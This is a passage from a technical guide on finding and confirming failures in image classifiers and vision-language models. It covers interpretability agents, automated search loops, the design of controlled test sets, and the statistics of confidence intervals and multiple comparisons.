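This is a small lead for a method that clearly won on predictiveness, but the two measures have different scales. If two descriptions are equally good, the judge's choice is close to a coin flip, which pulls the preference rate towards 50%. SAIA could be clearly better on 20% of the models and equal on the other 80%, and the result would be

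0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.

SAIA could also be better on 30% of the models, worse on 10% and equal on the rest. In general, a rate of 59% to 62% means that the share of models on which SAIA wins is 18 to 24 percentage points larger than the share on which it loses.

The reported margins of two or three percentage points may be too narrow, because ten judgements of the same pair are not independent. If GPT-4 gave the same answer every time it saw a pair, the sample would be 130 pairs, and the usual 95% margin would be about 8 points. The interval around the lowest preference rate would then extend down to just above 50%.

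SAIA does better on both measures, so the check probably helps it find the right cause more often. The judge's preferences are better evidence of how much it helps, because the agent doesn't optimise for them, and they suggest an improvement on perhaps one model in five. The larger gain in predictiveness shows that SAIA's descriptions fit generated images better, but the park bench example suggests that a description can do this without identifying the right cause.

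### Two attributes at once

Some models rely on two attributes together, so the researchers built ten more targets to test this. They used five pairs: a red bus in a city, a tie on a man in an office, a wooden bench on a beach, a vase with flowers in a home, and an apron on a woman in a kitchen. For each pair, one model required both attributes (AND) and the other required at least one (OR).

| Models | Agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
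|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 AND models | MAIA-style | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 AND models | SAIA | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 OR models | MAIA-style | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 OR models | SAIA | 3 | 1 | 1 |

SAIA found both attributes in 80% of the AND models, and the MAIA-style agent found both in none. With only five models, a difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about 5% of the time, but there is also good reason to expect SAIA to do better. Suppose the detector requires a wooden bench on a beach, and the agent has found only "wooden". The ten images that should score high then show wooden benches in various places, and most of them score low. The agent can see from this that its conclusion is incomplete, and it can identify the missing attribute because the few images that score high are all on a beach.

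For an OR model, the same incomplete conclusion passes. Wooden benches score high everywhere. Of the ten benches made of other materials, perhaps one stands on a beach. If that one scores 0.8 and the other nine score 0.08, the low group averages 0.15, still far below the high group. The agent therefore stops after finding one attribute, which is also the researchers' explanation for the poor result.

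The program could catch this case by checking individual images. If any image in the low group scored as high as those in the high group, it would send the conclusion back for another round, even when the averages were far apart. A badly drawn image would sometimes trigger an unnecessary round, but the extra rounds would also give the agent a chance to find the second attribute. The researchers instead propose a tree-structured search that forces the agent to keep looking for further reliances.

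### Reliances that run against expectation

SAIA's conclusions predicted scores better for models with common associations than for the 30 with reversed ones, such as a tie detector that scores ties higher on women. The conclusions about the reversed models still improved over the rounds at both strengths. The researchers think the backbone's assumptions limit the hypotheses it considers and lead to confirmation bias.

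This comparison matters because a language model can guess many of the common associations without an experiment. It could easily suggest women or kitchens if asked what might bias an apron detector. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes a stronger version of this problem in language-model research. Claude Opus 4.1 could list the parts of a well-known published circuit and their functions from memory, yet it never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. SAIA's backbone could make informed guesses about the common associations in its benchmark, though it could not recite them from a published finding. None of the three alternatives shows how well the backbone would do from the object's name alone.

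*Pitfalls* also offers a way to measure this. The paper mixed real experimental results with shuffled ones in increasing proportions. The agent's answers became much worse when more than 70% of the results were shuffled, so it had been using the evidence. A tester could do the same with SAIA by shuffling the target model's scores and checking whether the agent still reports that apron detectors favour women.

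The image generator is also biased. The base generator almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". The researchers tested the effect of this bias on a tie detector that relied on the wearer being a man. They replaced "a person" in the agent's prompts with "a man" in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of cases and with "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the reliance every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator favoured men. If every tie in the experiments is on a man, every image scores high, and the agent has no evidence that gender matters until it asks for a woman.

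In another experiment, the researchers replaced half of the agent's image prompts with empty text, so that the generator drew something unrelated. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of these cases and either ignored the images or changed its method, sometimes by editing a dataset exemplar instead. Because unrelated pictures are easy to spot, this result is weak evidence of how well SAIA detects subtler errors, such as a flag left on a pole when the prompt specified a bare one.

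### What SAIA found in CLIP and YOLOv8

The researchers then ran SAIA on two models used in practice. For CLIP, the score was the similarity between the picture and a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist". SAIA concluded that CLIP relies on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists and on conventional classrooms to recognise teachers. The other model was a version of the object detector YOLOv8 trained for autonomous driving. SAIA concluded that it favours cyclists seen from behind or at 45 degrees, and pedestrians walking side-on at a crossing.

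No one knows the correct answers for these models, so the researchers checked the conclusions on real photographs. They chose pictures that had or lacked each attribute and compared the average scores.

| Target model and object | Generated, with attribute | Generated, without | Real, with attribute | Real, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
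| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

The evidence is uneven, although the researchers call it strong support for all five conclusions. All three gaps for CLIP are smaller on real photographs. The gap for wine glasses falls from 0.06 to 0.01, and a gap that small could easily be noise. The gap for scientists holds up best, at 0.04.

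Both gaps for YOLOv8 are larger on real photographs. Detectors normally ignore objects below a minimum confidence, so an average confidence of 0.07 suggests that YOLOv8 misses many of the pedestrians who lack the attribute, which would be a serious failure in a car. But people away from a crossing may also be smaller in the picture or partly hidden, and either could lower the score. To test the effect of the crossing itself, a tester would compare pedestrians of the same size and visibility at crossings and elsewhere.

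The cyclist result shows why testing on real pictures is worth the effort. The gap was only 0.03 on generated images, so a tester who used only those might have dropped the hypothesis.

As with MAIA's black labradors, a lower score alone does not show a failure. CLIP's similarity to "A picture of a teacher" can fall from 0.25 to 0.23 outside a classroom without changing the label chosen by a classifier built on CLIP. The researchers say SAIA is meant to reveal such dependencies, and they leave it to users to decide which are harmful.

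### Agents that can report no fault

The results above come from SAIA's own developers. Later work on related agents bears on two open questions: how often such agents raise false alarms, and whether running experiments gives better results than a single pass.

*Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on target models, some of which had no fault. The agent, running on Claude Opus 5.5, examined two image classifiers, an object detector and a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of a picture. Its task differed from SAIA's. The planted faults were technical errors from moving a model to a new system, such as reversed colour channels, pictures rotated by 90 degrees or box coordinates in the wrong order. The agent could read the model's weights and make up to 50 calls to run it on images. It had to report whether there was a fault and, if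 so, identify it and repair it by editing the weights.

In 183 runs, 162 models had a fault and 21 did not. The agent repaired 123 of the faulty models and edited none of the sound ones, though with only 21 sound models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 13% at 95% confidence. The agent also missed some small faults, declaring the model sound when the fault had lowered performance by one to three percentage points. SAIA's benchmark could not reveal either false alarms or missed faults.

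The repairs also provided an outside check on the agent's explanations. Li and colleagues measured each repaired model on test images that the agent had never seen, so a wrong explanation could not pass just by fitting the agent's own test images, as the park bench description might. Repairs succeeded in 115 of the 124 runs with a correct diagnosis and in none of the 13 with a wrong one. A comparable check for SAIA would be to retrain the target model so that it no longer depends on the reported attribute, then measure whether it makes fewer mistakes.

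The study also compared the agent with a script that the researchers wrote after they knew the kinds of fault and had seen the agent's solutions. Of 48 faulty versions of the detector and the segmentation model, the agent repaired 33 and the script repaired 30. On five new kinds of fault that no script covered, the agent repaired all 15 models and the script repaired 4. The agent's advantage was therefore in finding faults that nobody had listed beforehand.

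The evidence on whether repeated experiments help is mixed and comes from studies of language models. In *Pitfalls*, which shares three authors with the SAIA paper, the agent made an average of 14.2 tool calls over 4.5 rounds for each model component. It did about as well as a single pass in which Claude wrote an explanation from a fixed set of results. But *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* reports that an agent testing competing hypotheses improved on one-pass explanations of features in Google's Gemma-2 models.

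The agent in *Pitfalls* chose its own experiments but had no separate stage for testing its final answer on new inputs, so its result isn't direct evidence against SAIA. That result does show that more experiments alone don't necessarily produce a better answer. SAIA's advantage over the MAIA-style agent must come from its check, which requires the agent to write down predictions before the images exist and then explain any exceptions.

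## Testing models that answer in words

MAIA and SAIA get a number from the target model for every image. A vision-language model that answers questions or writes captions returns text instead. A test for such a model consists of an image, a question and an expected answer, such as a photograph of four mugs, "How many mugs are on the table?" and "four".

If the model answers "three" when the correct answer is "four", the tester knows that it failed but not how close it came to answering correctly. Without a measure of closeness, a search has no score to improve step by step. The answer can also change from one run to the next, because these models usually choose each word partly at random. *VisionPsy-Nano* reports that the same picture and prompt could produce a normal answer in one run and an endlessly repeated phrase in another.

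A wrong answer may also come from how the question is worded rather than from the picture. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2026) found in *FuzzingRL* that rewording "Which one is closer to you?" as "Which one is closer to the camera?" could change a model's answer about the same picture.

Theodoridis, Mohandas and Sistu (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, use a model's activations to distinguish two kinds of error. They train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the correct answer from the activations. If the probe fails, they call the error perceptual. If the probe succeeds but the model still answers wrongly, they call the error cognitive, because the activations contain the information but the model doesn't connect it to the words. A tester who can't access the activations has to rely on control questions instead.

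### Finding failures by hand

In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) asked online workers to question a model about a photograph until the model gave a wrong answer. The model, MoViE+MCAN, had won a visual question answering competition in 2020. Workers needed about five tries and four minutes on average to find a failure.

Two other workers then checked each claimed failure. They judged whether the model's answer was wrong and whether the question was valid, meaning that the image was both necessary and sufficient to answer it. A question about the capital of the USA doesn't need the image, and "What is the person doing?" has no single answer if several people are doing different things. A third worker settled disagreements. The checkers upheld 28,522 of the 33,074 claimed failures and rejected about one in seven, even though a person had looked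 at the picture before making each claim.

Some of the surviving failures were specific to one trained copy of the model. The copy that the workers questioned scored 10% on the final questions, while a second copy, trained from a different random starting point, scored 27%. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the workers had partly adapted to the first copy. The other models also had a small advantage, because the researchers used part of the new dataset to choose which version of each to test. But 27% is still far below the human score of 91%, so most of the failures carried over to the second copy.

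BERT, a language model that received only the questions, also scored 27%. Most of the models that received both the questions and the picture did no better.

### The adapted procedure

A tester can adapt the loop for such models as follows.

1. Fix the question form. Write one question with a short answer, and use the same words for every picture.
2. Ask control questions without the picture, to find out what the model answers when it has nothing to look at and whether it understands the question.
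3. Repeat each query, starting a new conversation each time and using the same settings as the product.
4. Turn the answers into a rate. Work out the share of wrong answers for each picture, average these shares over the topic, and use the averages to choose the next topic.

When testing captions, the tester has to pick one kind of claim to check, such as whether the caption names an object that isn't in the image. Checking one kind of claim is narrower than the rule in AdaVision's captioning study and leaves less to the tester's judgement.

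Asking the same question about every picture makes the results comparable, but a failure may still depend on how the question is worded. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) collected pictures in which a model wrongly claimed to see an object, then asked about the object in 11 different ways. Averaged across these wordings, two versions of LLaVA-NeXT still answered "Yes" 82% and 79% of the time. PaliGemma averaged 72%, but only 31% for a wording close to one from its training. A tester should therefore try a few other wordings on the failed pictures before attributing the failure to their content.

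The simplest control is to ask the same question without the image. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that models often describe an image they have not received and base their answer on it. It defines a mirage score as accuracy without the images divided by accuracy with them. A model that scores 60% with the images and 36% without them has a mirage score of 0.6. For every model and benchmark pair in the study, accuracy without the images was larger than the gain from adding them, so every mirage score was above 0.5.

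The image matters more in some subjects than in others. Across the ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points. For 46% of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image, though a single model would score lower. Multiple-choice questions are especially easy to guess, so *AutoBench-V* (2024) adjusts the answer options to make guessing from the text harder.

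The control also helps explain failures. If the model gives the same wrong answer with and without the picture, it may be ignoring the picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label answers, but treats the label as indirect evidence, since an answer alone can't show whether the model used the picture.

A second control replaces the picture with a description in words. If the model gets this wrong too, the problem is probably the question.

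Once each topic has a failure rate, the program can use it to decide where to look next. The loop in *VisionPsy-Nano* draws its pictures from many datasets and gives each dataset *s* a chance proportional to

ε / N + (1 − ε) · r_s

where N is the number of datasets, r_s is the failure rate on dataset *s* so far, and ε is 0.35. The first term keeps every dataset in use, and the second favours those with more failures. The same formula works for topics. If a model's failure rates are 60% on partly hidden mugs, 30% on stacked mugs and 10% on mugs in full view, their chances of selection are 51%, 31% and 18%. These three rates happen to add up to 100%. With many topics, the tester should rescale the rates so that they do, or the second term will swamp the first.

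### Counting partly hidden mugs

Suppose the hypothesis is that a model leaves out mugs partly hidden by another object. The tester takes 20 photographs of different tables, each with one mug half hidden behind a box. There are five photographs for each total from two to five mugs. Xu and colleagues found that accuracy drops sharply above five objects, so photographs with more mugs would test a different weakness.

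No object in the pictures is large enough to hide a whole mug, because a completely hidden mug would make the expected answer unclear. *CAPTURe* (2025) tests that harder case by asking models to infer completely hidden objects from the pattern of the visible ones.

The tester asks the model, "How many mugs are on the table, including any that are partly hidden? Answer with a number." Without a picture, the model answers "three" every time. When the tester describes in words a table with three mugs in full view and another half hidden behind a box, the model correctly answers "four", so it can follow the instruction to include partly hidden mugs.

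The tester then asks about each picture five times, with these results.

| Wrong answers out of 5 | Pictures | Total wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 35 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 11 | 0 |
| All | 20 | 40 |

The failure rate is 40%, and the 95% interval would run from about 30% to 50% if the 100 answers were independent. They are not, because five answers about one picture share the same mugs, lighting and box. If a reflection makes one mug hard to see, the model may fail all five times, and asking another 500 times about that picture would reveal nothing about other tables.

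The independent cases are the 20 pictures. Each has its own failure rate (0, 0.4, 0.6 or 1), and the standard deviation of these 20 rates is 0.48. The standard error of their average is

0.48 / √20 = 0.107

For 20 cases, the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 2.09 standard errors, which gives 18% to 62%. This is more than twice as wide as the first interval.

Another way to see this is to work out how many independent answers the 100 are worth:

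100 / (1 + 4ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between answers about the same picture, and the 4 is the number of repeats after the first. If ρ is 0, the 100 answers are all independent, and if ρ is 1, they are equivalent to only 20 independent answers. In this example ρ is about 0.88, so they are equivalent to about 22, which means the 80 extra queries added about as much information as two more pictures would have.

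Asking once per picture would have found seven, eight or nine failures, a rate of 35% to 45%. With the same 100 queries, the tester could have asked once about each of 100 different tables and, at a 40% failure rate, obtained an interval of about 30% to 50%. Repeats still help distinguish stable failures from occasional ones, especially for models whose answers vary more. But once a few repeats show that the answers are mostly stable, it is better to use the remaining queries on new pictures.

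The model's answer without a picture changes how the tester should read these results. A model that ignored the pictures and always answered "three" would pass all five pictures with three mugs. If those five are among the 11 that the model always got right, they are no evidence that it can count hidden mugs, and its failure rate on the other 15 pictures is 40 out of 75, or 53%.

The wrong answers need the same check. With four mugs, "three" could mean the model missed the hidden mug or gave its usual guess. The pictures with two and five mugs can show which happened, because a model that misses the hidden mug will answer "one" and "four". The tester should also photograph the same tables with the box moved aside. If the model fails just as often on those pictures, hiding the mug is not the cause.

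### Four automated loops

Four published loops search for failures in vision-language models automatically. They differ in what they vary and in who marks the answers.

| Loop | Proposer | Images | Judge | Rounds | Target | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin and colleagues | Llama 3.1-70B suggests scenes, and the question stays fixed | Generated pictures, then real ones from Re-LAION-5B | An object detector | One pass with two searches | PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT | 72% to 82% of the pictures found, averaged over 11 wordings |
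| *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained during the search | 1,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection | Qwen3-VL-30B during training, Gemini 3 Flash for the results | Continuous training | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.6% of valid questions |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained during the search | COCO photographs | GPT-4o, or a person when it is unsure | 4 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | From 13.4% to 34.5% |
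| *VisionPsy-Nano* | Qwen3.6-27B | 52 public datasets | Qwen3.6-27B | 300 | A model with 460 million parameters | 78.3%, including partly wrong answers |

These rates are not comparable because each loop searched for failures differently. The models tested are also small and open, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

Augustin and colleagues found a way to restore the missing score. They always ask "Can you see a leopard in this image?", or the same question about another object, and read the probability that the model will answer "Yes". A program then adjusts the input of an image generator to minimise

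−log P(model answers "Yes") − log(1 − P(detector finds the object))

The first term falls as the target assigns a higher probability to a leopard being in the picture. The second rises if the generator draws an actual leopard. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, the total is 0.16. If the picture does contain a leopard and the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.9, the total is 2.31.

The program uses each generated picture to find 20 similar real ones. It keeps those that the target gets wrong and fetches 50 neighbours of each to check whether the failure recurs. PaliGemma, for example, mistook one group of pictures of beads for leopards. The researchers looked at 3,800 of the pictures found for PaliGemma. The object was present in 5.2% of them and another 7.8% were ambiguous, so the detector was fairly reliable. But the method needs the target's probabilities and access to its weights, and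 commercial services rarely provide either.

The other three loops vary the question. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL*, the questioner receives a reward when the judge rates its question as valid and the target answers it incorrectly. The reward is larger if the question differs from earlier successful questions about the same picture and if few earlier questions begin with the same two words. If nine stored questions already begin with "How many", the bonus for the opening words falls to 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

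When the researchers removed both bonuses, the failure rate rose from 47.6% to 66.7%, but the questioner kept reusing a few templates such as "How many" and covered 108 skills instead of 126. The version with the highest failure rate therefore found the least variety of failures. The failure rate also depends on the questioner. Qwen3-VL-8B failed on 29% of the questions from a 3-billion-parameter questioner and 39% of those from a 7-billion-parameter one.

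For comparison, the untrained questioner reached 32.2%, and the best method without reinforcement learning reached 39.9%. People agreed with Gemini in only 75% of cases when judging whether an answer was wrong. Random marking errors would tend to shrink the differences between methods. A greater risk is that the questioner learns to ask questions that its judge marks incorrectly. Using a separate model to mark the results reduces this risk, but the same questions can be hard for both models to mark. A person should check any individual failure before reporting it.

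Xu and colleagues involve people during the search. GPT-4o marks each answer five times, and the program accepts its verdict only if at least four marks agree, each with a reported confidence of at least 90%. A person marks the remaining answers. GPT-4o agreed with human markers on 88% of the accepted cases and 61% of the others, so the rule identifies doubtful cases well. Repeated marking doesn't catch every error, however, because GPT-4o can give the same wrong verdict all five times.

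The program pairs two questions about the same picture and skill, one that the target answered wrongly and one that it answered correctly, and trains the questioner to prefer questions like the first. After four rounds, the target's failure rate was still rising, but the rate on other models had levelled off or fallen. The researchers stopped there because the questioner had begun to adapt to the target in particular, as Sheng's workers may have done. GPT-4o failed on 16% of the final questions.

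Xu and colleagues also report that questions from their trained questioner fooled GPT-4o 34.5% of the time, against 7.6% for questions GPT-4o wrote. The 34.5% figure conflicts with the 16% above and matches the rate for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, so this comparison probably used Qwen as the target.

The loop in *VisionPsy-Nano* keeps a written list of weaknesses and uses it to plan new questions. The list began with 13 weaknesses that the researchers suspected. After each round, Qwen3.6-27B rewrote the list using the 40 most recent failures. It added 24 weaknesses, all within the first 51 rounds, including misreading stem-and-leaf plots and giving nonsense answers to simple arithmetic. Another 10,872 marked answers led to no new entries.

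The list may have stopped growing after about 50 rounds because the model writing the questions had stopped producing new ideas. The same model also marked the answers and kept the list, and the pictures came from the same 52 datasets throughout. Changing that model or the pictures is therefore a better next step than stopping or running more rounds.

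## Designing tests and confirming a failure

Every loop described so far can end with a claim like "ViT-H/14 labels bananas on kitchen countertops 'microwave'". That claim can be wrong even if every picture collected so far fits it. Before reporting it, the tester has to look for counterexamples, then measure the failure rate on pictures not used in the search.

### Retrieved, generated and edited pictures

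The right source of pictures depends on the question.

| Source | Question it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved photographs | Does the failure happen on pictures that people really take? | Things that usually occur together stay together, and rare scenes may be missing |
| Generated pictures | Does the failure happen in combinations that photographs seldom show? | The generator may add or omit things, and its failure rates may not hold for photographs |
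| Edited pictures | Does changing one thing change the model's answer? | The edit may fail, or change more than the tester asked |

Most photographs of bananas on countertops also show cupboards, tiles or a kettle. A hundred of them can show that the classifier fails in real kitchens, but not whether the countertop or the cupboards cause the failure. An image generator can draw a countertop in a garden, or a kitchen with no countertop in view. But *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* warns that poor image quality can make results less reliable for rare concepts. The generator may therefore do worst on the scenes the tester can't find in photographs.

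Editing gives the clearest evidence about a cause, because each picture serves as its own comparison. Suppose the tester takes 40 photographs of bananas on garden tables and edits each one to put the banana on a kitchen countertop. In 26 pairs, the edit doesn't change whether the classifier is right. In 12, the classifier is right before the edit and outputs "microwave" afterwards, and in 2 the reverse happens. Only the 14 pairs that changed help measure the edit's effect. If the countertop made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time.

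The edit itself might still be causing the errors. To check, the tester can edit the same 40 photographs again, replacing the garden table with a different garden table. If about 12 of these pairs also change from right to wrong, the countertop is not causing the errors. This is a stricter control than LANCE's unchanged captions, because the editor has to redraw as much of the picture as it did when adding the countertop.

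A tester cannot use generated or edited pictures to measure how often the failure occurs in use, because the tester decides how many of each kind to make. A sensible order is to find the failure in photographs, use edited or generated pictures to work out the cause, and then return to photographs to measure the rate.

### Four groups of pictures

A set of bananas on countertops can't test the hypothesis by itself. If the classifier outputs "microwave" for 28% of them, the cause might be the countertop, the banana, the two together, or something else that all the pictures share. The tester needs four groups, or cells:

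| | On a kitchen countertop | Somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | Bananas on countertops | Bananas on garden tables, kitchen chairs, shelves |
| No banana | Lemons on countertops | Lemons on garden tables, kitchen chairs, shelves |

The cells without a banana contain a lemon because the classifier has to choose a label from its list, and an empty countertop may not fit any label. The classifier might then output "microwave" only because no other label fits better. "Lemon" is on the list, so a correct answer is always available.

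Some of the pictures in the right-hand column should come from kitchens. If they all came from gardens, the test would compare kitchens with gardens, and a classifier that associates any part of a kitchen with microwaves would seem to confirm the hypothesis about countertops.

No picture in any cell should contain a microwave. The tester then counts how often the classifier outputs "microwave" in each cell. Counting all errors would be misleading, because the classifier may misclassify some lemons for unrelated reasons.

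The table below gives five possible sets of results, with 50 pictures in each cell. The percentages are invented.

| Banana, countertop | Banana, elsewhere | Lemon, countertop | Lemon, elsewhere | What the tester should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 2% | 6% | 0% | The countertop causes the error mainly when a banana is on it |
| 28% | 2% | 26% | 0% | The countertop causes the error with or without a banana, so the hypothesis is too narrow |
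| 28% | 30% | 2% | 0% | Bananas cause the error wherever they are, so the hypothesis is wrong |
| 28% | 26% | 30% | 28% | Something common to all four cells causes the error, so the hypothesis is wrong |
| 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% | The failure has not recurred |

Suppose the hypothesis is that a classifier outputs "microwave" more often for bananas on countertops than for bananas elsewhere. The hypothesis is refuted if "microwave" is no more frequent for the countertop bananas. The tester should write down this criterion before running the model, because almost any result can seem to fit a hypothesis afterwards.

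In the first row, the countertop raises the rate by 26 percentage points for bananas and by 6 points for lemons. The difference between these effects is

(28 − 2) − (6 − 0) = 20 points.

This number measures how much the error depends on having both a banana and a countertop. It is less certain than any of the four rates because it combines the sampling error of all of them. With 50 pictures per cell, the 95% interval runs from roughly 5 to 35 points. The top two cells are enough to test whether countertops cause errors on bananas. Planning a repair requires all four, because a fix that covers only bananas would leave the classifier failing on lemons in the second row.

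Gao and colleagues used similar comparisons to check a repair. For each group of failures they had fixed by further training, they looked for contrasting topics with a different correct label. For "banana on kitchen countertop", these were "microwave in kitchen" and "dishwasher in kitchen". A classifier that had merely learned never to output "microwave" would do well on the banana topic but badly on the microwave one. Some other contrasts kept the scene but left out the object, such as a fireplace with no broom or black tea with no lemon. Accuracy over the 19 contrasting topics stayed between 91% and 92%, so the repair had not simply moved the errors elsewhere.

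### Checking what is in each picture

A picture belongs in a cell only if it shows what the cell requires. A person or a detector should check every picture for whether the banana or lemon is there and recognisable, whether a countertop is visible, and whether there is a microwave. A microwave at the edge of the frame would make the classifier's answer acceptable under Gao and colleagues' marking rule.

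Whoever checks the pictures should not see the classifier's output. (Similarly, MAIA's separate describer isn't given the hypothesis.) Suppose the classifier fails on 10 of 50 pictures, and the countertop is hard to make out in 20 of the 50, including 4 of the failures. Removing all 20 doubtful pictures leaves 6 failures in 30, so the rate stays at 20%. But a checker who knows the outputs may judge the passes more strictly and remove only the 16 doubtful passes, which would raise the rate to 10 in 34, or 29%.

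The rule for which pictures count also has to be clear. Johnson and colleagues give the example of stop signs "far away from the camera", where two people could sort the same pictures differently. They wrote a labelling guide for their own study. A guide for countertops might require a fixed kitchen worktop with the banana resting directly on it.

Edited pictures also need a check that the edit worked. *Marmot* (2025), which describes a system for correcting individual objects in generated pictures, includes a case in which the editor UltraEdit failed to turn a green apple blue. The system checks each edit and can retry with a different random seed. Retrying takes more computing time, but a tester can do the same, provided the decision to retry depends only on the picture. Someone who keeps editing until the classifier outputs a wrong label such as "microwave" will eventually get a failure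 from almost any hypothesis.

An edit can also succeed but change something else. The editor may add the countertop but also make the banana smaller or darker. Checking only for the countertop would miss this. A person can compare the two versions side by side and list every difference, or a program can compare the pixels inside the banana's outline and reject the pair if they have changed much.

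The tester can also reverse the edit. If the classifier outputs "microwave" after the garden table becomes a countertop, the tester changes the countertop back. If the output is still "microwave", the first edit probably made some other change that affects the classifier.

### Why errors alone mislead people

In Johnson and colleagues' study, only about half of the hypotheses that people formed from groups of errors were correct. Three people saw each group of pictures. For groups from the two slice discovery algorithms, their three hypotheses were equivalent only 25% of the time and all different 30% of the time.

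In one group, everyone agreed on the description "broccoli on pizza." But 20 pictures usually fit several descriptions, and a tester working alone may test only the first one that comes to mind. A tester can reduce this risk by asking a second person to describe the same failures without seeing the first description, then testing both.

The success rate is approximate. Johnson and colleagues left out 44 of the original 180 hypotheses because they could not find 15 matching pictures for each, so the result provides little evidence about rare scenes. With only 15 pictures, the 95% margin of error around an accuracy of 60% is about 25 points, which is larger than the 20-point drop they required, so some hypotheses could have passed or failed by chance alone.

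### Drawing a fresh sample

A search that uses earlier failures to find new ones can't also measure the overall failure rate. If an AdaVision folder for bananas on countertops holds 14 failures among 30 pictures, that mainly shows that the search works. The failure rate for such pictures in general could be far lower.

To measure the rate separately, Gao and colleagues searched LAION-5B using only the written name of the topic, without blending in any earlier pictures. They marked the first 50 results that fit the description, leaving out any picture a user had already seen during the search.

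Searching by the written name alone also tests the description. If the classifier fails only on granite countertops, AdaVision will keep finding granite, but a search for "banana on kitchen countertop" will also return wood and steel. The failure rate will then drop, and the tester will know that the description is missing something.

A newly collected file can contain a picture that was already used, because many websites publish the same stock photograph in different sizes. Gao and colleagues compared their test pictures with the ones they had used for further training, and treated two pictures as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings was above 0.95. The same rule can remove copies within the new sample, which would otherwise make it seem larger than it is.

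The first 50 results are not a random sample. For each object, Johnson and colleagues measured their detector's accuracy on the 100 pictures that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of [object]" and on every test picture of that object.

| Object | Accuracy on the 100 closest pictures | Accuracy on all pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 88% | 76% |
| Train | 81% | 73% |
| Giraffe | 98% | 83% |
| Skis | 62% | 74% |
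| Broccoli | 88% | 58% |

CLIP may favor pictures in which the object is in plain view, which are also easier for the detector. This can hide a real failure. Suppose the detector finds the broccoli in 60% of the retrieved pictures of broccoli on pizza. The topic doesn't look like a failure when compared with the detector's 58% on all broccoli pictures, but it is 28 points below the 88% on broccoli pictures that CLIP retrieved in the same way. For skis, comparing a topic with all pictures could instead create a false alarm, because a topic with 62% accuracy is 12 points below the accuracy on all ski pictures but no worse than the accuracy on the retrieved sample.

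The comparison group should therefore come from the same source and the same kind of search as the pictures of the suspected failure. If the suspected failure is on bananas on countertops, the comparison group could be the first 50 suitable results for bananas on other surfaces.

Testing on pictures from a second source shows whether a failure is specific to one collection. Gao and colleagues took another 50 pictures per topic from Google's image search and removed any that duplicated their LAION-5B pictures. The average failure rate was only slightly lower on the Google pictures. If a failure disappears in the second source, the tester should look for features that the first source's pictures share, such as watermarks or studio lighting.

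### How much fifty pictures can show

Suppose the classifier outputs "microwave" for 14 of 50 fresh pictures of bananas on countertops. The observed rate is 28%, but another 50 pictures would give a somewhat different number. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. If p is the observed rate and n is the number of pictures, its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

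where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.28 and n = 50, this gives 0.296 ± 0.121, or about 17% to 42%. The tester can be fairly confident that the failure is common, but not whether it affects one picture in six or two in five.

The Wilson interval is useful here because it also works when failures are rare. If the model passes all 50 tests, the simpler formula, p ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of 0% to 0%, even though 50 passes don't prove that the model never fails. The Wilson interval for the same result is 0% to 7%.

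Now suppose that the classifier outputs "microwave" for 1 of 50 bananas elsewhere. That rate is 2%, with an interval of about 0.4% to 10.5%. The difference between the two groups is 26 points, and its lower limit combines the uncertainty of both rates:

26 − √((28 − 17.5)² + (10.5 − 2)²) = 12.5

The upper limit, found in the same way, is about 40 points. Even at the lower limit, countertops raise the error rate substantially, so 50 pictures per group are enough to confirm the failure, but not to compare it with a similar failure in another model. Halving an interval's width takes about four times as many pictures. With 56 failures in 200 pictures, the interval narrows to 22–35%.

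These formulas assume that the tester fixed the number of pictures in advance. Suppose a topic has a true failure rate of 10%, and a tester looks at one picture at a time and stops at the first failure. The tester reports 100% if the first picture fails, or 25% if the first failure is the fourth picture. Over many such sessions, the reported rate would average 26%, more than twice the true rate. Stopping whenever the rate looks high enough also inflates it, though usually by less. A rule such as "mark 50 pictures, then stop" avoids the problem.

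### Counting the hypotheses tried

If a hypothesis predicts whether the model's score will be high or low no better than a coin toss, it has about a 0.6% chance of being right about at least 16 of 20 pictures. A predictiveness score of 80% from a single planned test of 20 pictures is therefore good evidence that the hypothesis has some predictive value. A tester who tries many hypotheses, however, will sometimes see a good result from a bad one.

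If the tester tries ten worthless hypotheses independently and keeps the best, the chance that at least one reaches 16 is

1 − (1 − 0.0059)¹⁰ ≈ 5.8%.

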